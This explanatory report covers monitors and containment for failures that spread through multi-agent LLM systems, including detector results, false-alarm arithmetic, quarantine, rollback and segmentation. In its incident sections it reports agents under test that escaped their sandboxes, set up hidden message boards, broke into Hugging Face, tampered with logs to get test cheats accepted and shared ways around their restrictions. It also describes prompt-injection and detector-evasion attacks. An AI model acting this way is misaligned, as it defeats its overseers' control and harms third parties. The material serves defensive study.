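The published formulas probably don't match the software exactly. Dividing by the row and column totals fixes λ₁ at 1 in every turn, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so λ₁ can't grow as it did in the example and as the rule requires. In a one-way chain, like the purchasing team's messages, every link becomes 1 after the division. Both singular values are then always 1, the gap is always 0, and the alarm could never sound. The test for an abrupt change, however, is too easy to pass. It compares the relative change in the ratio with the absolute change. The ratio never exceeds 1, so the relative change is always larger and the test passes whenever the gap shrinks.

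Venkatesh and colleagues report that these parts do affect their results, so their code presumably computes something slightly different from the formulas. Anyone who rebuilds the detector from the formulas alone may get a different detector. The case for using the gap as a warning sign therefore rests mainly on their test runs. In those runs, the gap stayed wide during harmless work and shrank by 59% in attacks spread mainly through conversation, 74% in attacks through tools and memory, and 85% in attacks that coordinated several agents.

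### Naming the agents involved

After an alarm, CASPIAN uses the stored tables to identify three agents. The origin is the agent with the most outgoing influence when the alert began. The amplifier has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence, and the bridge has the highest product of the two. For example, an agent with 2 units of incoming influence and 6 outgoing has a ratio of 3 and a product of 12. Another with 5 incoming and 5 outgoing has a ratio of 1 and a product of 25, so it's the better candidate for the bridge.

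In the most favourable setting, CASPIAN identified the right origin in 86% of successful attacks, the right amplifier in 81% and the right bridge in 73%. It got all three right in 51% of them, and in 33% in the least favourable setting. Bridges are the hardest to identify because a busy coordinator also receives and sends a lot when there is no attack. An operator who automatically cuts off the agents CASPIAN identifies will quite often cut off the wrong one.

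### What the tests found

Venkatesh and colleagues took 727 scenarios from two existing collections, TAMAS and ACIArena. Of these, 558 contained an attack and 169 were harmless. They ran every scenario on four frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which produced 2,908 traces, with GPT-5.4 as the main model behind the agents. For a fair comparison, they measured how many attacks each detector caught when it also flagged 5% of the harmless runs. The results for AutoGen were:

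| Detector | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Attacks caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13% | 8% |
| Three message filters | 28–36% | 20–25% |
| Judge model, one turn | 41% | 22% |
| Judge model, last five turns | 53% | 34% |
| Judge model, last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Judge model, whole trace | 71% | not possible |
| Three graph detectors | 62–65% | 48–52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

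Detectors that cover more of the run generally rank higher. CASPIAN's lead over the graph detectors is too large to be sampling noise, but part of it comes from having more data. When Venkatesh and colleagues restricted CASPIAN to messages, it caught an average of 61% of attacks across the four frameworks, about as many as the graph detectors. Most graph detectors use a single channel, so an operator might gain as much from logging memory and tools as from using CASPIAN's mathematics.

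The 87% is also a favourable figure because it comes from AutoGen, the easiest of the four frameworks. The average over all four was 79%. For LLM Debate, the figure is 84% in the comparison with other detectors but 72 to 76% in the breakdown by type of attack. The 79% average fits the lower figures better.

The table's two columns also measure different things. For the false-positive comparison, Venkatesh and colleagues used the strongest score in each finished trace. The early-detection figures use the live alarm, and they don't report how often that alarm sounds in harmless runs. An operator therefore can't assume that CASPIAN catches 79% of attacks within five turns at a 5% false-positive rate. The 5% figure is also based on little data, since it amounts to about eight false alarms in 169 harmless runs on AutoGen.

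Venkatesh and colleagues tested their own method and left attackers who adapt to it for future work. An attacker who knew the rule could try to spread a claim slowly enough to resemble ordinary cooperation. Every harmful scenario in their test was an attack, so the test did not cover accidental cascades.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), from Oxford and Amazon, ran an outside test of two of the rival graph detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. They rebuilt both for a film recommendation system with 100 agents representing users and 50 to 200 representing films, and compromised a quarter of each group. G-Safeguard, which also cuts off the agents it flags, reduced contamination among the user agents in every setting but did almost nothing for the film agents when connections were sparsest. BlindGuard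 helped the user agents moderately and the film agents very little, except in the densest setting. Hu and colleagues suspect BlindGuard struggles because some films have many more contacts than others, which makes normal behaviour hard to define. They didn't test adaptive attackers either.

### Why most alarms would be false

In the test scenarios, attacks outnumbered harmless runs by more than three to one. With that mix, about 98% of CASPIAN's alarms on AutoGen would be correct. Cascades should be much rarer in everyday use, so the share of correct alarms would be far lower.

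Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a cascade and a company processes 100,000 runs. Of the 100 cascades, the monitor catches 87. But it flags 5% of the 99,900 clean runs, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 87 of the 5,082 alarms are real, so staff have to investigate about 58 alarms for each cascade they find.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 cascades at the same false-positive rate would raise the share of true alarms to only 2.0%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.087%, or one false alarm per 1,150 clean runs, for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector has a rate this low would take about 3,400 clean runs without a false alarm, 20 times the number of harmless scenarios in the CASPIAN test.

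Other detectors have similar or worse false-alarm rates. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites work in which formal monitors, which check recorded traces against fixed rules, caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. A defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrieved texts, mostly because they contained language that resembled instructions, as technical documentation often does. Agents that delegate work write such language all the time, so a filter could easily flag a higher share of their legitimate messages.

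The chance of a filter error also grows with the number of messages in a run. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a clean run of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If a slower detector examined only the 5,082 alarms, kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 78 real and 250 false alarms would remain, so nearly a quarter would be real. This assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models with similar training.

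A company can tune a monitor to raise very few alarms. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI used a system to check tens of millions of traces from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level. That is at most one alert per 10,000 traces, whereas a 5% rate would have produced at least 500,000 alerts. It is harder to measure how much the system missed. OpenAI says it flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this doesn't account for cases that employees didn't notice.

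### Delay against speed of spread

An alarm within five turns can be early or useless, depending on how fast failures spread through the system. In the five-agent mesh that Xie and colleagues modelled, the equation gives a coverage of 78% after two rounds and 97% after five. An alarm in the fifth round would help staff clean up but would prevent almost no further spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, about one more assistant was infected every two time steps, so two or three would be infected during the same delay.

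In nearly all of the attacks that Hu and colleagues reproduced, contamination or leakage rose quickly, then slowed and levelled off. Faster early growth didn't always lead to a higher final level. A detector can therefore perform well on average over a whole run even if most of its alarms come too late to limit the spread.

In the CASPIAN tests, a turn took about 19 to 30 seconds during successful attacks, so five turns took about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Software can react in that time, but a person who has to read the trace first usually can't. In response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

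### Alarms without a response

That attack is the best-documented case of monitoring in a real agent system, and the slowest part was not the software. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, each in its own sandbox. They coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, which they had improvised inside an internal store for software packages. OpenAI gives this timeline in its technical report:

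- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On July 5, after heavy use had crashed the store, another alarm led responders to find that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered.
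- The tests resumed on July 7, and a day later agents had built a new message board.
- The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began containment the next day.

The June alarm was correct and came two weeks before the break-in. A more sensitive detector would have made little difference, because staff had the information but underestimated it. Frequent false alarms probably make this mistake more likely, since people learn to expect a harmless explanation.

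The later delay was long even for a human response. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours (2026). About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13. A response on the next working day would have been too late to stop the cheat but early enough to prevent the break-in.

OpenAI ran these tests without the automatic review that it applies to its products. It says its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but this is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight. The case still points to a common weakness, since companies often switch off safeguards in exactly the tests where they expect dangerous behaviour.

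### The cost in computing and attention

CASPIAN added between 84 and 287 milliseconds to turns that took 13 to 30 seconds, an overhead of less than 1%, and it needs no extra calls to a language model. The time taken by part of its computation can grow with the cube of the number of agents, so with ten times as many agents, that part could take a thousand times as long. This time is negligible for a team of five, but Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test CASPIAN on hundreds of agents.

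Judge models cost much more because they read the text. Suppose a run has 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each. A judge that reads the trace once at the end processes 50,000 tokens. A judge that reads the last ten turns after every turn processes 455,000, and one that rereads everything so far after every turn processes nearly 1.3 million. The most thorough live judge can therefore cost more than the agents it monitors.

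Human attention is probably the larger burden. If each of the 5,082 alarms in the earlier example took 15 minutes to check, staff would spend about 1,270 hours, or almost 15 hours per real cascade. A single large incident can also produce more text than people can read. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the agents in the Hugging Face case posted more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about five working weeks to read them, without checking anything else the agents did.

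For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to examine the incident. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found it unreliable for this kind of work, but a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They noticed no lies in its analysis, though they weren't confident they would have caught one. The same concern applies to any judge model that runs on the same model as the agents it watches.

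### Logs and privacy

A monitor can only use what the operator records. CASPIAN uses records of messages, reads and writes in shared memory, tool calls and their results, and runtime data. In a company that uses agents to onboard new hires, those logs would gather addresses, salaries and bank details in one place, where the people who investigate alarms could read them. Isolating an agent from the payroll system protects this data less if many staff can read a copy of it in a log.

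Recording less reduces this risk, but it also means catching fewer attacks. Across all frameworks, CASPIAN caught 79% of attacks with all four channels, 75% without the execution data and 61% with messages alone. Execution data is the least sensitive of the four because it contains no text, so there is little reason to leave it out. An operator could also delete the original text after converting it into vectors. But staff who received an alarm could not then check what the agents had written, which they would need to do because there are so many false alarms.

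The logs also have to be stored where the agents can't alter them. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheats. If a compromised agent can edit the records a monitor reads, the monitor may report that everything is normal.

### Channels nobody monitors

CASPIAN starts from a map of which agents can influence which others, and discards any event between agents that the map doesn't connect. This removes noise when the map is right. In the Hugging Face case, where each agent was supposed to work alone, the map would have had no links, so the monitor would have discarded the evidence of the message board.

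Agents can also communicate through channels outside the company. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, independent researchers describe about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were apparently supposed to read the internet for a timed research task but not write to it. They found a way to post anyway, and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe this group was separate from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A complete record of OpenAI's internal messages would not have contained these posts, but a log of the agents' web requests might have.

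People had edited that wiki only 20 times in the previous decade, so thousands of posts from automated accounts stood out by volume alone. Operators can watch their own systems for similarly unusual traffic, such as many agents with unrelated tasks suddenly using the same obscure site or folder.

Operators can also test for hidden channels before an attack by repeating Xie and colleagues' codeword experiment with agents that aren't supposed to be connected. If an agent repeats the codeword, the map is missing a link. The test finds only channels that the agents use while it is running, and it fails if they pass on the content in different words.

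## Cutting links, quarantine and rollback after an alarm

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a correct alarm two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The alarm didn't prevent the break-in because only a response to an alarm changes what agents read or do. Most responses stop some legitimate work along with the failure.

### What an operator can do

Suppose a monitor flags the reader in the purchasing team just after it has summarised the hostile PDF. The operator has several options:

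- Drop the message, so that the records agent never receives the summary. The hostile text is still in the reader's context, so its next message may contain it too.
- Cut the reader's outgoing links. Nobody receives its messages or files any more, but it can still read and use its tools.
- Quarantine the reader, which cuts it off from the other agents in both directions while the rest of the team keeps running.
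- Revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords and access tokens it uses for email, files and other services. Quarantine alone doesn't do this. A quarantined mailer with a working password could still write to the supplier.
- Restore an earlier state by replacing memory and files with copies from before the failure.

Only restoring removes a claim that other agents have already stored. The other actions limit where it can go next.

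### Choosing which agent to cut off

Three of the graph detectors also intervene based on their scores. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each agent's messages into vectors at the end of every round and places them on the communication graph. A graph neural network then uses each agent's data and its neighbours' data to estimate the probability that the agent is under attack. Before the next round starts, G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags. It learns from labelled examples of attacked teams, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

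Operators rarely have labelled examples of attacks, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its model only on harmless runs. It simulates suspicious agents by adding random noise to the vectors of some agents' answers, and the model learns to place normal agents close together and the altered ones further away. After training, BlindGuard scores each agent by how much it differs from the team as a whole and cuts off those with the highest scores.

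*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang) trains its detector during the run. The detector compresses the history of the agents' answers and links, then tries to reconstruct it. An agent whose answer or links are reconstructed badly gets a high score, and GUARDIAN removes the highest-scoring agent after each round. In one example, four agents had to work out how many red marbles were in a bag. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent after the first round and, after the second, an agent that had made an honest mistake. The remaining two agreed on the right answer.

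Comparing agents with the rest of their team works only if the majority is right. If four of the five purchasing agents are already using a wrong delivery time of six days, the one still using the correct six weeks is the outlier. A detector like BlindGuard could well cut off the only agent that can correct the others. An early response is therefore especially important with these methods.

### Results by layout

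Wang and colleagues ran tests similar to those of Miao and colleagues. Both groups gave teams of agents multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, made some of the agents argue for wrong answers, and let the team talk for three rounds. Their "attack success rate" is the share of agents that give a wrong or malicious answer, which is closer to coverage. The table shows that share after the third round. Wang and colleagues' figures are averages over five models, while Miao and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini.

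| Layout | Wang: no defence | Wang: G-Safeguard | Miao: no defence | Miao: G-Safeguard | Miao: BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48% | 29% | 42% | 19% | 24% |
| Tree | 48% | 31% | 33% | 19% | 24% |
| Star | 55% | 30% | 50% | 19% | 22% |
| Random | 54% | 29% | 42% | 19% | 30% |

The layout clearly affects how far the wrong answers spread when there is no defence, but it hardly matters with G-Safeguard. In Wang and colleagues' tests, cutting links prevented most of the spread but did little to correct the 25 to 28% of agents that were already wrong before they had exchanged any messages.

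BlindGuard does worst in the random layout. Miao and colleagues think this is because irregular links make an agent's neighbours a less reliable guide to how it should behave, and because a wrong answer can still spread by several other paths after BlindGuard cuts a link.

G-Safeguard also worked on teams much larger than the eight-agent teams it was trained on. With 65 agents, it reduced the share of agents that were wrong or malicious after three rounds from 51% to 12%, and with 80 agents from 23% to 2%.

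It does not always help, though. Wang and colleagues tested 100 combinations of model, layout and attack, and in eight of them the final share was higher with G-Safeguard than without it. Six of the eight were attacks through tools, including all four layouts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the share rose by 3 to 8 percentage points.

Detectors that learn from labelled attacks also work less well on unfamiliar ones. When Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memory, 11 to 19% of agents ended up wrong, compared with 2 to 8% when it was trained on poisoned memory. For BlindGuard, which doesn't learn from attacks, the figure was 7 to 13%.

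Miao and colleagues also tried a simple attack designed to get past BlindGuard, in which compromised agents imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while defending a wrong one. Between 21% and 28% of agents ended up wrong, about the same as with the ordinary attack. A more determined attacker would probably do better, and Miao and colleagues say that BlindGuard may fail against messages crafted to stay close to normal ones.

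Zhou and colleagues measured whether the whole team answered correctly. In a team of four GPT-3.5 Turbo agents with one attacked, GUARDIAN raised accuracy on maths problems from 32% to 52%. With no attacker and only the agents' own errors to contain, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%. In that second setting, the gain over an undefended team shrank from 27 percentage points with three agents to 8 with seven, which suggests that the method does not scale well, although the researchers say it does.

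All three methods act only after a round finishes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already compromised some of the other agents by the time G-Safeguard identifies it.

### Harmless agents that lose their links

In the main BlindGuard tests, the researchers compromised exactly three agents in every team and had the detector flag exactly three, so for every attacker it missed, it cut off a harmless agent instead. The published scores are consistent with teams of eight agents, five of them harmless. If the teams were that size, BlindGuard wrongly cut off an average of 0.5 to 1 harmless agent per run in the tests shown in the table, or 11 to 19% of all harmless agents.

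An operator wouldn't know how many agents are compromised, so Miao and colleagues also ran a version that flags every agent above a fixed score. Against prompt injection, it did about as well as the original except in the star layout, where the final share was 27% instead of 22%. Against poisoned memory, the final share in the star and random layouts was between 15% and 16%, up from about 9% with the original.

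In one case, BlindGuard mistakenly flagged the harmless agent at the centre of a star network. The attack came from an outer agent and reached the centre, but the wrong answer spread no further because the centre had been cut off from passing anything on and the outer agents had no links to each other.

In that test the mistake also did very little harm, since every agent had received the question and could answer it alone. If the central agent had been a manager handing out tasks, the team would have stopped working. The real attacker would also have kept its links, so it could have started again as soon as the operator reconnected the central agent.

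Miao and colleagues traced some of the other errors to differences in style. Harmless agents drew suspicion when they used an unusual format or added an assumption that no other agent made. Malicious agents escaped notice by staying on topic and raising plausible doubts. Styles differ much more in a real team, because agents such as a mailer and an analyst do different jobs.

Zhou and colleagues report that GUARDIAN's false discovery rate, the share of removed agents that were correct, ranged from 8% to 31% across four sets of questions and three kinds of failure. This differs from a false-positive rate, which would also take into account the harmless agents that GUARDIAN left alone. The figures come from tests in which something had gone wrong, whereas in a run without failures every removal would be a mistake.

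Zhou and colleagues argue that wrongful removals do little harm because the remaining agents can do the same work. Miao and colleagues' tests without any attack support this: teams that answered 90% of questions correctly with no defence still scored between 88% and 92% with BlindGuard or G-Safeguard. But the argument only holds when agents are interchangeable, as when they all debate the same question. The purchasing team has only one mailer, so if a detector cuts it off, no recommendation goes out.

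### Blocking a claim instead of an agent

Xie and colleagues built a defence that leaves every agent and every link in place and removes single claims from messages. They argue that operators often can't rewire a framework's connections, and that doing so would disrupt the agents' roles. Their governance layer intercepts each message before delivery and processes it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into claims small enough to check one at a time.
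2. A small language model compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass, claims that contradict it fail, and the rest count as uncertain.
3. Depending on the setting, the layer forwards uncertain claims with a warning, verifies only those from influential agents, or verifies them all. Verification combines a search for evidence with a judgement by GPT-4o-mini.
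4. If any claim fails, the layer holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it deletes the failed claims and forwards any that are still uncertain with a high-risk warning.

Xie and colleagues call the return of a message "rollback", but the layer doesn't restore any files or memory.

Suppose the reader agent in the purchasing team reports a delivery time of six days. The record contains nothing about delivery yet, so the claim is uncertain. In the setting that uses the least compute, the layer passes the claim to the records agent with a warning. In the strictest setting, the layer looks for evidence. If it can search the PDF, it finds "six weeks" and returns the summary to the reader agent.

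The design depends heavily on the record being right. If the layer wrongly confirms "six days", it will block the correction to "six weeks" as a contradiction. Xie and colleagues therefore chose the comparison model mainly because it rarely passes unsupported claims. On a set of human-labelled claims, it passed 2.3% of those that did not follow from the record, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall.

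They also tested what happens without each part of the layer, using its strictest setting:

| Version | Runs with an uninfected final product | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 | 41 |
| Screening without blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 | 86 |
| Blocking without screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 | 52 |
| No splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 | 78 |

In the main tests, the complete layer kept 94% of runs uninfected in this setting. Without the power to block, it did no better than no defence, since the two results, 2.2% and 3.1%, differed by far less than the variation between runs. This version also used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended team, more than any other version in this comparison.

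This is the most direct evidence that detection alone doesn't contain a failure. It is also a worst case for monitoring, because nobody was there to act on what the layer detected.

### Acting late

Xie and colleagues also varied when the correction came. When they intervened at step 2 of a run, there had already been an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, meaning rounds in which agents had produced material based on the false claim. The average was 2.9 for interventions at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

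They take this as evidence of "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction as agents build on each other's work. The measurement doesn't really test that, because it includes pollution from before the intervention, so a later intervention will almost always have a higher count. A direct test would compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

The figures are still a reasonable guide to how much needs cleaning up. In the purchasing team, an operator who acts after the first message has to correct one summary. If the operator acts four messages later, the wrong delivery time has already affected the order history, the stock calculation, the recommendation and the notes file.

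### How a failure comes back

A cleaned agent can pick up the same failure again from other agents. In the five-agent mesh, the chance of this was about 84% per round while the other four still held the claim. Cleaning agents one at a time is therefore nearly useless in that mesh unless the operator also cuts their links.

Restarting an agent can also bring back hostile text from storage. The agent may load its start-up instructions, memory and list of scheduled tasks each time it runs, including any hostile text saved in them.

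In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested how an agent's permissions affect whether an infection spreads and persists. When an infected agent could write files but not send messages, the infection stayed in its files without spreading. When it could send messages but not write files, the infection spread but did not persist. So an operator who responds to an alarm by blocking an agent's messages, and later unblocks them without cleaning its files, may restart the outbreak.

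Zha and Wang built a defence around the order of three events. Hostile content enters a stored file, the agent later loads that file into its context, and it then takes a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent, running a command or changing its own memory. Their defence has to ensure that no file *f* ever goes through all three in this order:

tainted write to *f* → *f* loaded into the model → high-risk action

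A file is tainted if its content comes from an outside source or from an agent that has read untrusted material. Four mechanisms break the sequence at different points:

- The system seals start-up and identity files, so an agent can't change them while it runs.
- It refuses to load a tainted file into the model's context while the agent still has high-risk powers. Ordinary software may still check the file and return a limited result, such as an error code.
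- New memories have to fit a fixed format and pass checks for injected instructions before the system trusts them. Free-form summaries don't qualify.
- An agent that has read untrusted content from outside loses its high-risk powers.

The last of these comes close to revoking credentials automatically, and it doesn't need an alarm. A separate procedure outside the model has to restore the agent's powers, so the agent can't get them back by declaring itself clean.

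Zha and Wang prove that the sequence can never complete under these rules. If the hostile content arrives through a stored file, the system refuses to load it. If it arrives directly from outside, the agent loses its powers before it can pass the content on. The proof assumes that the system labels all tainted content correctly and controls every route by which content reaches the model, which would be false if it overlooked a single shared folder.

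In the researchers' tests, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and ordinary work continued. They applied it to only one of their three frameworks and have not yet published how much it slows the agents down.

The rules could hamper a team like the purchasing one. The reader's only job is to read suppliers' documents and summarise them for the others, but it would lose the right to send messages after opening the first PDF. Some outside procedure would have to approve each summary, and the system's safety would then depend on how good that procedure is. The defence also doesn't protect against an agent that misreads a trusted document, because no untrusted content is involved.

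### What a restore has to cover

To restore a system, an operator first has to find out when the failure began. A backup from an hour before the alarm is no use if the reader opened the PDF the day before. Xie and colleagues' layer can help because it can also process old logs, even from systems that never ran it, to reconstruct which agent introduced a claim and which agents picked it up. CASPIAN also names an origin after an alarm, though not always the correct one.

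The restore then has to include every place where the claim may be stored. In the purchasing team, this means the order history, the notes file, each agent's memory and any scheduled tasks the agents have created. The operator should stop every affected agent before restoring any of them, so that an infected agent can't pass the claim back to a clean one. The operator also has to delete the PDF, or the reader will open it again.

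The clean copies must come from somewhere the agents can't write to. Zha and Wang's system starts from files with a trusted digital signature, which reveals any later change. An agent's statement that its memory is clean is very weak evidence, because the same memory influences its answer.

A restore also deletes legitimate work. If the operator returns the notes file to last Monday's version, the file loses everything the team has correctly recorded since then, and somebody has to go through the later entries and decide which to keep. Restoring the file can't undo what has already happened outside the system. If the mailer has sent the recommendation and the manager has placed the order, the company still has to deal with the supplier about that order.

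### The cost of a wrongful quarantine

Because real cascades are rare, an operator who quarantines an agent after every alarm will mostly interrupt harmless work. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, automatic quarantine would disrupt about 57 harmless runs for each cascade it interrupted. That may be worthwhile for agents that can make bank transfers, where one missed cascade could do more harm than 57 delays, but it is harder to justify for agents that draft meeting notes.

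An attacker can also try to provoke quarantines. Miao and colleagues tested teams in which one compromised agent deliberately gave irrelevant answers to draw the detector, BlindGuard, away from its accomplices. BlindGuard handled this fairly well, with only 17 to 19% of agents wrong after three rounds in the chain, star and random layouts. But a detector that can cut off only a fixed number of agents may use one of those cuts on the decoy. An attacker who can make harmless agents look suspicious can cause the defence to shut down the team.

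Operators can reduce the disruption from false alarms by starting with an action that is easy to reverse. For example, the system could hold a flagged agent's outgoing messages while a slower detector checks the run, and quarantine the agent only if that detector also flags the run. With the second check from the earlier example, the number of harmless runs that end in quarantine would fall from 4,995 to about 250. However, the system would miss about nine more cascades, and every alarm would cause a short delay.

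## Segmenting the network of agents

Quarantine cuts an agent's links after an alarm, when a failure has often already spread. An operator can also remove links before the agents start work. These restrictions don't depend on a detector, so they work even against a failure that nobody notices. But they also stay in place when nothing is wrong, so the agents permanently lose any useful information the missing links would have carried.

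### What each restriction stops

The mildest restriction removes links that the work doesn't need. In the purchasing team, the mailer needs only the writer's draft, so the operator can stop the mailer from reading the notes file. A hostile sentence in that file can then reach the mailer only through the writer. But a claim needs only one path to spread, and in the codeword experiment by Xie and colleagues, a five-agent chain with only four links still reached 92% coverage.

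One-way links let an agent read another's output without sending anything back. If the analyst can read from the records agent but not write to it, an error by the analyst can't get into the order history, but the agents downstream of the analyst get no protection. Xie and colleagues also ran the codeword experiment on a chain in which each neighbouring pair had a 30% chance of a return link. Final coverage was 82%, lower than in the strictly one-way chain, although with 20 trials per layout the difference may be due to chance. Return links wouldn't be expected to increase coverage, because a codeword that starts at the top has already passed through the agents they lead back to.

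An operator can also divide the agents into groups that communicate only through a gateway, a program or model that checks each message between groups. A claim can still spread through the whole group where it starts, and it reaches the other groups if it passes the check. Like a message filter, the gateway would probably pass a delivery time that is wrong but plausible.

Groups need separate memories too, because a shared notes file would reconnect them. If each group has its own file, a false note stays in the group that wrote it unless an agent copies it into a message. *AgentSafe* (2025) gives some evidence that controlling stored data helps in different layouts. Its defence manages the agents' data in a hierarchy, and the researchers tested it on chains, cycles, trees and complete graphs of 4 to 10 agents. Without the defence, their security index (lower is better) rose from 54 in a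 chain of four agents to 70 in a chain of ten. With the defence, the index stayed between 35 and 50.

Fixed fields limit what a link can carry. The reader could return a supplier's name from an approved list, a price and a number of days, and ordinary software would reject anything else. This would block the supplier's hidden sentence, but adding a single free-text field for comments would let it through. Wrong values can also pass the format check, such as six days instead of six weeks, or a ranking that the hostile PDF has influenced.

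### Rules on which agent may call which

Operators can also leave the links in place and restrict when agents may use them. ControlValve, a 2025 design by Jha, Triedman, Wagle and Shmatikov, belongs to this type. Xie and colleagues built a guard modelled on it, as a baseline for their own defence, which works in three steps:

1. It derives the permitted transitions between agents from the list of agents, the communication graph, the allowed tools and the task instruction.
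2. While the agents work, it compares every transition with these rules.
3. If a transition breaks the rules, it rejects the transition and looks for another permitted route, up to a fixed limit.

Suppose the rules for a purchasing task allow only the route from the reader to the records agent, then the analyst, the writer and finally the mailer. If the hidden sentence makes the reader call the mailer directly and order it to send out a file, the guard blocks the call, however convincing the order is. The PDF can't add a route either, because the guard doesn't derive the rules from it.

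The guard checks whether a message follows a permitted route, but not whether its content is true. The wrong delivery time therefore still reaches the mailer, and so does the hidden sentence if each agent copies it. Strict rules can also block useful messages outside the permitted route, such as the analyst asking the reader to look at the PDF again. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the guard often stopped the agents' work along with the infection.

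### Dividing a team of twelve

In a hypothetical mesh of twelve agents with no gateway, each agent sends every other agent one message a day. The mesh has 12 × 11 = 132 one-way links and carries 132 messages a day, and a false claim can reach all twelve agents.

The operator divides the 12 agents into three groups of four. Each group keeps its 4 × 3 = 12 internal links, so 36 of the 132 direct links remain, and messages on the other 96 must go through the gateway. The operator could reduce this traffic by having each group send one daily summary to each of the other two.

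| | Mesh | Three groups, every message allowed | Three groups, summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links between agents | 132 | 36 | 36 |
| Largest group a claim can reach without passing the gateway | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Messages through the gateway per day | 0 | 96 | 6 |

The gateway protects much better when it handles little traffic. Suppose it misses 10% of hostile messages, and every message that leaves an infected group carries the claim. If the gateway accepts every kind of message, the infected group sends 4 × 8 = 32 messages to the other groups each day, and the chance that at least one gets through on the first day is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. If the group can send only two summaries a day, the chance is 19% on the first day and 65% after five days.

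These figures assume that every check is independent, but a gateway may well judge the same text the same way every time. Dividing the network also helps much less inside the infected group. The spectral radius there falls from 11 to 3, which is still too high to stop a claim that agents rarely drop, as in the split team of five.

One-way traffic between the groups would limit the damage further. Suppose a research group sends summaries to an analysis group, which sends its own summaries to a group that places orders. Even if the gateway missed everything, a claim would reach 12 agents if it started in the research group, 8 if it started in the analysis group and 4 if it started in the ordering group, or 8 on average. But the group most exposed to hostile documents usually has to come first, because it supplies the others with information.

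### Where a failure starts

Most experiments compare whole layouts instead of single restrictions. The table shows how far a claim can travel in four layouts of five agents if every agent passes it on. In the hierarchy, a manager exchanges messages with two team leaders, one of whom exchanges messages with two workers.

| Layout | One-way links | Claim starts at the best-placed agent | Claim starts at the worst-placed agent |
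|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 4 | Everyone within four steps | Nobody else |
| Star | 8 | Everyone within one step | Everyone within two steps, through the hub |
| Hierarchy | 8 | Everyone within two steps | Everyone within three steps, through the manager |
| Mesh | 20 | Everyone within one step | Everyone within one step |

In a star network, a worker's error can spread only if the hub adopts it. Xie and colleagues tested this in LangGraph and CrewAI, which they had set up as stars. A false claim planted in the hub reached every agent in both systems, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

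The figures for workers are oddly low. If the teams had four agents, as in the related tests, a single infected worker would already put coverage at 25%, so the worker that received the claim must often have failed to adopt it or never had a turn. The second explanation is plausible because LangGraph's supervisor activates one worker at a time. The hub may therefore have filtered out less than it appears to have.

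*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also points to hubs as the weak spot, reporting that star networks were more susceptible to attack. To compare different agent networks, the researchers modelled their workflows as repeated rounds of the same kind of exchange. The paper's own measures of a network matched its behaviour in operation better than traditional graph measures did, which is another reason not to rank layouts by a single number such as the spectral radius.

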